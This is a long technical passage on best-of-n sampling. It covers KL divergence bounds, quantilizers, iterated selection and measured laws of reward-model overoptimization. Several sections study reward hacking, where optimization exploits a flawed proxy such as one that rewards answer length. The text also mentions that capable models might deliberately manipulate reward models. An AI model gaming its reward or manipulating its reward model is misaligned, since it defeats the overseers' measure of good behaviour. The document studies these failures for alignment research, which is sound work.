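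Beirami and colleagues bound this gap by (n−1)/2 times the probability that two draws match. This bound grows linearly with n, whereas the bound for the KL divergence grows quadratically. If no answer has a probability above one in a million and n = 1,000, the win rate is off by at most 0.0005, while the corresponding bound for the divergence allows an error of 2 nats. The win-rate error also can't exceed one half, and it approaches ε/2 as n grows, where ε is again the probability of the highest-scoring answer. Researchers have less need of a formula for the win rate because they can easily measure it directly by comparing pairs of answers.

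### What this does to published plots

In plots of best-of-n against KL divergence, researchers usually measure the reward or win rate from samples but compute the divergence from n using the formula. The formula never underestimates the divergence, so each point is either in the right place or too far to the right. Points too far to the right make best-of-n seem to need more divergence for a given reward than it does. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves, including those of Gao and colleagues, conservative. In an extreme case, best-of-1,000 in the toy model, the formula gives 5.9 nats when the true divergence is 0.69.

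Because the formula can overstate best-of-n's divergence, it can place best-of-n too far to the right on a plot with divergence on the horizontal axis. This matters when the plot also includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning, since researchers usually estimate that policy's divergence from its own samples, which doesn't shift it to the right. If best-of-n comes out ahead, correcting its divergence can only increase its lead. If it comes out behind, part of the deficit may be due to the overstated divergence.

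The error is small for small n and grows with n, so it stretches the right-hand end of the curve. Once n is well beyond the number of answers the model is likely to give, the policy and its reward hardly change as n increases. But the formula's value keeps rising, so the plot shows a long plateau where there should be a single point. A reader could easily mistake this plateau for a sign that the reward model has stopped helping. If the true reward peaks and then falls, the peak belongs at a lower divergence than the plot suggests.

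Averaging over prompts can hide how much the formula's accuracy varies between them. Suppose that half the prompts in a test set resemble the question about France, with a limit of 0.11 nats, and the formula is exact for the other half. The average divergence of best-of-64 is then 1.64 nats, about half of the 3.17 nats the formula gives, although on each prompt the formula is either exact or far too high.

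### How often models repeat themselves

This matters in practice when models repeat answers, which they often do when the answers are short. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice opinion questions as various people, at temperature 1. They asked each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times, and in 57% of the combinations the model gave the same answer every time. In those cases best-of-50 would have had only one answer to choose from, though the formula gives 2.9 nats. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model picked 42 in 78% of attempts.

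Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily help. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a language model's ratings stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2, with 20 samples per case. If one answer has nearly all the probability, it still does after a moderate increase in temperature.

Longer answers repeat less often. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B produced a new text in almost every run at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, which is meant to remove the randomness, only 24% and 9% of their outputs, respectively, were distinct. Exact repeats are therefore rare for open-ended prompts at ordinary temperatures, and the formula should be close to the truth for moderate n.

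Texts with different wording can still have much the same content. *NoveltyBench* (2025) drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and grouped those that were equivalent in substance. Models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an analysis of 1.1 million poems by 16 models, found that the poems appear unique individually but draw on a small stock of words, openings and rhymes. KL divergence treats each wording as a different answer, so the formula can be accurate for such texts. But if a model's answers have only three distinct meanings, all equally likely, the KL divergence over those meanings can't exceed log 3, or 1.1 nats, however large n is, and any further divergence comes from the wording.

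Post-training seems to make repetition worse. Jang and colleagues asked models to sample from stated distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured what share of the probability was misplaced. For the open model OLMo 2, the misplaced share was 24% before post-training and rose with each of the three stages, to 44%. Bagirov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on programming problems pushed the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model's output towards zero. The trained model solved 26% of problems on the first attempt, up from 21%, but 52% within 128 attempts, down from 54%.

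Most of these measurements are on models from 2024 or earlier, and none gives the KL divergence of best-of-n itself. They do suggest that the formula should be accurate for paragraph-length answers from a lightly trained reference policy, like the summaries for which Stiennon and colleagues used it. It is least reliable for a heavily post-trained model that answers in a word or a number. In that case, counting the repeated answers is enough to check whether the formula is reliable.

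## What makes best-of-n a yardstick, and in what sense it is bounded

To test how a reward model holds up under optimization, an experimenter needs to optimize against it by a known amount, and then by the same amount against a different reward model. Best-of-n suits this purpose because, once the experimenter chooses n, the result depends only on the reference policy and on how the reward model ranks that policy's answers. This is true even though the formula for the amount of optimization gives only an upper bound.

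### The case for best-of-n

We know exactly what distribution best-of-n samples from, which we don't for a policy produced by training. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) write this distribution in a form that links it to reinforcement learning. If no answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n−1)·log u). Best-of-n is therefore the tilted policy for a reward of log u and a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(n−1). For example, perfect reinforcement learning on this reward with β = 0.016 would produce the best-of-64 distribution. Moving an answer from the bottom 1% to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top raises it by only 0.69, so best-of-n mostly works by avoiding bad answers.

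Choosing n also puts a ceiling on the KL divergence before any sampling. With PPO, the experimenter sets β and the number of updates, and learns the divergence afterwards. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained web-browsing models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and stopped their PPO runs at KL divergences of 10.5, 6.8 and about 12 nats respectively. They chose these stopping points by comparing rewards at different KL budgets, and also used human evaluations for the largest model.

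Best-of-n has no training run to tune. Nakano and colleagues list fourteen settings for PPO, including the step size, the KL coefficient and the number of answers per update. A PPO policy can therefore turn out badly because of the reward model or because of a poor setting, such as the wrong step size. Sessa and colleagues ran a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm with four values of β between 0.001 and 1, and both the reward and the divergence depended heavily on β. The reference policy for best-of-n still needs some tuning. Nakano and colleagues tuned its sampling temperature and the number of passes over the training examples, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the reference policy and reinforcement learning.

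Finally, best-of-n depends only on how the answers are ranked, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change its result. It does change the result of reinforcement learning with a fixed β. In the toy model, rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 0.91 give the same 75/25 split as best-of-2. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises the odds from 3:1 to 9:1 and the KL divergence from 0.13 to 0.37 nats, while best-of-2 still gives 75/25. Being unaffected by scale makes best-of-n useful for comparing reward models, since two of them can agree on every ranking and still use very different scales.

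All of this makes best-of-n reproducible. Whether a nat of best-of-n is equivalent to a nat of reinforcement learning is a separate, disputed question.

### One pool of answers for every n

Nakano and colleagues describe an estimator that gets the whole curve of gold reward against n from one pool of answers. Running best-of-n separately for each n from 1 to 64 would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 answers for one prompt, and would yield only one noisy measurement of gold reward for each n.

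Draw N answers to the prompt and sort them by proxy reward. Any n of them amount to a fair run of best-of-n, because they are independent draws from the reference policy. So one can take every possible group of n answers, note the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy reward, and average over the groups. There is no need to list the groups. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom wins a group only if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 answers below it, so its share of the wins is

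C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

The four summaries of the post about the forgotten work schedule already have invented proxy rewards, and we can add invented gold rewards. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked summary wins none of them, the next wins one, the next wins two, and the highest-ranked wins three. The table shows the resulting weights for n = 2 and the other values of n.

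| Summary | Proxy | Gold | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong week | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omits the question | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete but clumsy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Complete | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated gold reward | | | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it gets noisier as n approaches N. The top answer has a weight of n/N, so it gets half the weight in a prompt's estimate at n = N/2 and all of it at n = N. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many prompts, or by drawing a pool much larger than the largest n they need.

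Reinforcement learning offers no such shortcut. Each point on its curve is a different network, which has to write its own answers.

Nakano and colleagues had no gold reward that they could easily compute, so they used a second reward model, trained on comparisons that the first had not seen. They found that its scores predicted well how humans would rate best-of-n answers against alternatives up to n = 64, the largest value they tested. They expected the predictions to become too optimistic at some larger n. The second reward model is also a proxy and may share some of the first one's faults.

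In human evaluations, people preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from the model after reinforcement learning to its single answers from before that training 58% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

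This doesn't show that selection is generally better. Best-of-64 used far more compute per question. The team also suggests that its reward model may have been harder to overoptimize by selection, because most of the model's training data came from the reference policy and from best-of-n. Combining best-of-n with reinforcement learning brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. This may be because both optimize the same reward model, or because reinforcement learning makes the answers less varied, leaving best-of-n with less to choose from.

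### A bound on the average and a bound on every answer

Best-of-n is bounded in two senses. The analytic formula bounds the KL divergence, which is an average over answers. A pointwise bound also limits how much likelier any single answer can become.

A bound on KL divergence alone would limit only the average log probability ratio, so individual answers could still become far more likely. For example, a policy could behave like the reference policy 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, give one particular answer whose probability under the reference policy is 10⁻²⁰. Its KL divergence would be only 0.40 nats, less than the 0.64 that the formula gives for best-of-4, but that answer would be 10¹⁸ times as likely as under the reference policy.

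Best-of-n can't do this, because no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was. The proof takes two lines:

1. Best-of-n returns y only if at least one of the n draws is y.
2. Each draw is y with probability p(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most n·p(y).

The argument doesn't depend on the reward. It holds however one breaks ties, and even for a reward model designed to pick the most harmful answer available. It also applies to any set of answers, such as all those that contain a working phishing email. If the reference policy gives an answer from the set with probability p, best-of-n does so with probability at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is never more than n·p.

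The two bounds are the ends of a single family. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n, which have an order α and give more weight to the answers whose probability has grown the most as α increases. The bound is

(1/(α−1)) · log( n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ).

This approaches the analytic formula as α approaches 1, and it approaches log n, the log of the largest possible factor, as α goes to infinity. For n = 64, it rises from 3.17 nats in the limit at α = 1 to 3.47 at α = 2, 3.90 at α = 10 and 4.16 in the infinite limit.

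For rare harms, the pointwise bound is more useful. If the reference policy gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in a million. More generally, if the harm of each answer is a non-negative number, the expected harm under best-of-n is at most n times the expected harm under the reference policy. This holds even if nobody knows how harmful each answer is.

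Using the bound does require some knowledge of the reference policy, however. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers without a single failure. And the bound says almost nothing about common faults. If 5% of the reference policy's answers contain a certain flaw and the reward model happens to favor it, best-of-64 can return a flawed answer 96% of the time. (Whether a small n prevents reward hacking depends largely on how common the exploitable answers are.)

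The bound is also one-sided, since it doesn't limit how much less likely best-of-n can make an answer. The probability of the lowest-scoring answer drops from p to pⁿ. If a reward model gives low scores to answers with a needed safety warning, best-of-n may nearly eliminate those warnings.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor reached the same kind of guarantee in a different way, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market. If the system simply maximizes profit, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility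 and picks at random from the top 10%.

A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action in the top 10% ten times as likely, and no action gains more than that. Taylor showed that its expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n has the same guarantee as best-of-n.

Any policy that satisfies the cost guarantee for every possible cost can raise the probability of an answer by at most a factor of n. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within that limit by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked answers by the full factor until they add up to one. Best-of-n raises only the very top answer's probability by the full factor, so it selects less strongly than a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top 1/n.

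A language model can act as a quantilizer by sampling until an answer scores above a threshold, a procedure Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. It needs 1/w draws on average, where w is the chance that a draw passes, and its KL divergence is log(1/w). Usually w is unknown, but if the procedure stops at draw M, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. The threshold is hard to choose in practice because the top 1/64 begins at a different score for each prompt. Best-of-64 needs no threshold and always stops after 64 draws.

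*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee breaks down. It splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and lowers the base distribution's average reward by k, it lowers the average reward of a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n by at most n·k. If the remainder can also be positive, however, harms and benefits may cancel out in the base distribution but not in the selected answers. Suppose a quarter of the answers have a hidden harm of 3 and the rest have a hidden benefit of 1, so the average is 0. If the harmful quarter scores highest on the proxy, a quantilizer that samples from the top quarter always does 3 points of harm, and best-of-4 loses about 1.7 points on average. This loss can be arbitrarily large if the hidden benefits are unlimited.

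Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and the robot trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. These quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem. Best-of-n from a language model doesn't have this approximation error, because it samples from the reference policy itself.

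### How far n reaches

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, so reaching a large divergence takes a very large n. In the OpenAI post on optimizing proxies, Hilton and Gao call this the method's main limitation and consider best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimization. In tasks such as summarization, they could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall, and they hoped that better methods would eventually allow much larger divergences. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats, and about 440,000 to match the roughly 12 nats of the largest WebGPT model trained with PPO.

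This is useful as a safeguard. A developer who doubles n by mistake adds at most 0.69 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take over a billion answers to each prompt. But the need for so many answers only limits optimization done through a single round of selection among complete answers.

### Selecting again and again

Suppose developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-4 answers, so that a single draw is now as good as the best of four was. They then train the new model on its own best-of-4 answers, and so on. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, because drawing n answers for every query is expensive, as *Faster WIND* (2024) notes.

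If the copying is exact and the reward doesn't change, then after one round of best-of-4, an answer's original quantile is at most u with probability u⁴. For the best of four such answers, the probability is (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore the same as best-of-16, and ten rounds are the same as best-of-4¹⁰, where 4¹⁰ is about a million.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Answers drawn per prompt | KL formula in nats |
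| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 12.9 |

Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, but after ten rounds it is 12.9 nats from the start, about twice the sum of the steps. The total is the average, over the final policy's answers, of the log of how much more likely each answer has become. Nearly all of these answers come from the very top of the original ranking, and almost every round made them close to four times as likely, which adds nearly log 4, or 1.39 nats. The largest factor by which a single answer's probability can increase grows from four after one round to about a million after ten.

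This is close to how some developers have trained models. Sessa and colleagues tested it on a news summarization task, with rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4. When they trained a model to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original policy, the reward leveled off, sooner for smaller n. With repeated rounds, the reward kept rising and the policy kept moving away from the original. At a given KL divergence, the repeated version reached about the same reward as the single-round version, as expected from the equivalence. The team used a refined form of the method, built on best-of-2, to train Google's Gemma 1.1 models. They see not having to choose n in advance as an advantage, but it also leaves the method without a built-in limit.

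A trained network also only approximates its target. It may assign some answers far more than n times their original probability, so even after one round of training the pointwise bound no longer strictly applies.

Selecting block by block can also exceed the ceiling, because the blocks' KL bounds add and their pointwise bounds multiply. With three blocks and n = 4, a particular 48-token summary can become up to 4³ = 64 times as likely, although the model generates only as many tokens as it would for four whole summaries. Selecting every token from four candidates would raise the KL bound to 30.5 nats. The actual KL divergence would be lower because the candidates would often be the same token, but n = 4 would no longer be a good measure of how hard the model had been optimized.

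The same applies to a system that selects at every step of a longer task. If it takes the best of eight candidate actions at each step, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely, and a particular sequence of twenty actions about 10¹⁸ times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

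## How the true reward rises and falls as n grows

With a pool of answers that have both proxy and gold rewards, an experimenter can plot the gold reward of best-of-n for every n. The horizontal axis of such plots usually shows d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, rather than n. On this axis, best-of-4 is at 0.80, best-of-64 at 1.78, best-of-1,000 at 2.43 and best-of-60,000 at 3.16.

### Why plots use the square root of the KL divergence

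A small change to a policy raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the change, but it changes the expected reward in proportion to the change itself. In the toy model with one good and one bad answer, suppose each has probability one half and their rewards are 1 and 0. Shifting the probabilities to 55/45 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats and raises the expected reward by 0.05. Shifting them twice as far, to 60/40, quadruples the KL divergence to 0.020 nats but only doubles the gain in reward to 0.10. The reward curve would therefore rise almost vertically and then bend if plotted against the KL divergence, but it starts as a straight line when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

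In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found nearly straight lines of this kind when they trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. They reasoned that small changes to the starting model should raise the reward steadily, because nobody had optimized that model for this reward. They took the nearly straight lines as a sign that most of the training stays in the range where changes are small. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward for a given KL divergence.

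The argument from small changes has limited use for best-of-n, because best-of-64 makes the top answer 64 times as likely. But there is also a limit proportional to d that holds for changes of any size.

### The most reward that K nats allow

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then no policy within K nats of the reference policy can have an expected reward above μ + σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives this bound from known results in probability theory. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The version of the proof below also spells out an inequality that they take as known.

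1. Choose any t > 0 and reweight the reference policy p by exp(t·(r − μ)). This gives a tilted policy q*, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy q, the definition of KL divergence gives KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ p) − t·(E_q[r] − μ) + log Z.
2. The left side can't be negative. If q is within K nats of p, then t times its gain in expected reward is at most K + log Z.
3. Z is the average of exp(t·(r − μ)) under the reference policy, which for a Gaussian equals exp(t²σ²/2). The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2.
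4. This holds for every t. The limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Under this bound, a gain of one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats, two take 2 nats and three take 4.5.

The proof uses the Gaussian assumption only in step 3, and it still works if Z is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Distributions with this property are called sub-Gaussian, and their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Any reward with a fixed minimum and maximum is sub-Gaussian for some σ. With somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to K itself. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* points out that a better optimization algorithm can't exceed the bound, which only a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails can raise.

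The proxy reward of best-of-n is the highest of n draws. By a long-known bound, the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Replacing log n with the KL divergence of best-of-n tightens the bound a little. For n = 64, the first bound is 2.88 standard deviations and the tighter one is 2.52, while the actual expected maximum is 2.34. For n = 1,000, the three numbers are 3.72, 3.44 and 3.24. If the proxy rewards are roughly Gaussian, the proxy reward of best-of-n should therefore rise almost linearly with d.

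The same limit applies to the gold reward if its tails are light enough, but selecting on a proxy may raise the gold reward by much less than the limit. The same paper shows that if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any answer, the gold gain of best-of-n differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, and so by less than 2ε for any n. The gold reward can therefore keep falling further behind the proxy only if the proxy's errors become larger among the highest-scoring answers.

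### An early test with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in 2020 to compare how well different scores remain useful under optimization. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, used each score to select the best one, and had people judge the results. Best-of-2,048 is 6.6 nats from the reference policy by the formula.

One of the scores was ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The other three were reward models: the team's two main ones, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about three-quarters as much data. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and it seemed to fall much faster after the peak.

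A score's agreement with labelers on unselected summaries gives only a weak hint of how well it will work on the summaries it selects. For pairs from the same supervised model, ROUGE agreed with the labelers 58% of the time, the smaller main reward model 66% and the larger one 71%. For pairs from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, ROUGE fell to 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models fell to 57% and 62%.

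Each point on these curves needed many new human comparisons, which limited how precisely the team could trace them. The experiment showed that quality can peak and that the peak depends on the score, but it did not produce a general formula for the curve's shape.

### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues could measure the curves much more finely because they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Their reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which they had first trained on human-written responses to a broad range of instructions, the same data OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

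The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers generated by the reference policy. The team always treated the answer with the higher gold reward as the preferred one, because labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities had given noisier results. It trained its proxies (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. It left out two smaller proxies because they were barely better than chance.

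For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-n and measured the average gold reward of the selected answers, using the estimator that computes this average for every n from one pool of answers. They shifted and scaled the gold reward so that the reference policy's answers averaged 0 with a variance of 1. An answer with a gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

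The gold reward R of best-of-n followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The first term, αd, is the straight line that one would expect from the previous arguments. The second, −βd², is small at first but eventually outweighs it. (For reinforcement learning, a curve with log d in place of the d inside the brackets fitted better.)

The team calculated d from n with the analytic formula, so this is really a law about n. It can accurately predict the effect of n even where repeated answers make the formula overstate the true divergence.

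A smooth curve is easy to fit with two adjustable numbers and a free choice of formula, so a successful prediction is more convincing evidence than a good fit. The researchers chose the form of the law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and curves fitted to the earlier range predicted the results accurately. The extrapolation was shorter than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because d rose by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

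The proxy reward was harder to describe, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula for it. It kept rising, and at large distances it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well enough overall.

The law describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. The paper gives the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

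| n | Answer, abridged | Proxy | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

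The proxy reward never falls, because increasing n within one pool only adds candidates to choose from. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-10 returned the riddle's correct answer, "a sponge", but the proxy scored "a tornado" higher. The gold model isn't reliable here either, since it scores "a pothole" slightly above "a sponge".

### Where the curve peaks

The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

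d = α/2β,

and the gold reward there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At d = α/β, twice as far out, the gold reward is back to that of the reference policy. Since the KL divergence is d², this point has four times the divergence of the peak.

For a hypothetical proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 answers. Doubling β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 1.25, or 1.56 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 12 answers. The maximum gold reward falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.63.

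| n | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the better proxy, selecting from 60,000 answers loses only 7% of the maximum gain. With the worse one, the gain has disappeared by n = 1,400, and at n = 60,000 a single random answer would be much better than the selected one.

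The two proxies are hard to tell apart at small n. At n = 4, their gold rewards differ by only 0.13, while the standard deviation of individual answers is 1. Estimating β from small n therefore requires many prompts, because βd² has hardly any effect there.

The parabola can't hold for all d if the gold reward has Gaussian-like tails. The √(2K) bound also applies to the negative of the reward, so with σ = 1 the gold reward can't fall below −√2·d. In the example with β = 0.4, the parabola would cross that line at about 36 nats. No best-of-n experiment will reach that point, but the curve must eventually flatten out or at least fall more slowly than the law implies.

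Gao and colleagues also tried a larger reference policy, with 6 billion parameters. It gained less from best-of-n because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This suggests that the best n depends more on the reward model than on the policy, although the experiment covered only two policy sizes.

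### Noise and unfamiliar answers

The researchers interpret α and β as the effects of two different faults in the proxy. They start with a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. An answer can then score highly because it is good or because it was lucky, and selection favors both. If the gold reward and the noise are both Gaussian, the share of the proxy gain that is real equals

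Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the standard deviation of the gold reward, and so a quarter of its variance, 80% of the proxy gain is real. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the gain is real. This is known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, after regression to the mean. It makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward as a measure of this effect.

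This kind of noise can't explain why the true reward falls. With noise alone, the true reward would gain a constant positive share of what the proxy gains, so it would rise whenever the proxy did. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's mistakes in scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Selection then favors longer and longer answers, past the point where more length helps. They expect such failures to account for most of β.

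Best-of-n can select answers unlike almost all of the proxy's training data, even though both come from the reference policy, because the highest-scoring answers are rare. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 answers, of which only about three would rank in the top 1/60,000 for their prompts. The proxy was therefore trained on almost no data showing whether such answers are good.

β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their number of parameters. On the team's reading, larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers. This fits the data, but the experiment didn't separate the two faults by, say, adding a known amount of noise to a proxy. The calculation about noise also depends on its assumptions. Independent errors with light tails are harmless in this sense, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) confirms in a more general setting, but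 heavy-tailed errors may not be.

The researchers warn that the law might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their own models weren't capable enough to do this.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Developers can reduce a proxy's errors by collecting more comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and found that fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped, whatever the size of the proxy. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a much higher one. α and β didn't change with the amount of data in any simple way, so the team had no formula for the effect of more data.

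Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theoretical model, there is a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up. A policy may use these comparisons but must stay within K nats, on average, of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain is then at most

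σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The four-step proof above gives the limit with K. The limit with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest-reward answer among roughly 2pM, and the bound on the maximum of that many Gaussian draws gives the limit with M.

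To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the researchers compare every pair among √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws some of the ranked answers that suit the prompt and picks the highest. When K and the amount of data are large, its gain is about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The same holds if the labels are noisy as the Bradley–Terry model describes, although it may take more comparisons.

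Collecting more data therefore has strongly diminishing returns. If p is 1% and M is 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.2 standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit to 4.7.

The model mostly leaves out generalization to new answers, without which real reward models would not be useful. It treats the gold rewards as independent, so a comparison between two answers carries no information about a third. The number p loosely represents the ability to generalize, but nobody can measure p directly. The theorem also doesn't predict a fall in the gold reward, only that the limit on the gain stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). Predicting a decline requires the further assumption that the policy relies on a proxy more than the data justify.

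The team tested the dependence on M with newer and larger models than those of 2022. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. Pairing the answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total.

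For each type of proxy, the researchers tested ten versions, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, for values of n up to 8,192 (8 nats), and recorded each version's highest average gold reward. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks.

With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and exact labels, f(M) = √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation between the peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The peak grows much more slowly than either power of M, the amount of data.

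For the smallest proxy with exact labels, log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, and the difference between its fit and that of √log M was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted this proxy slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Its fit was looser for the 4-billion-parameter proxy than for the smallest one, but its advantage over log M was larger. With the tilted policy instead of best-of-n, √log M and log M accounted for 97.0% and 96.3% of the variation for the largest proxy, and 99.1% and 98.8% for the smallest.

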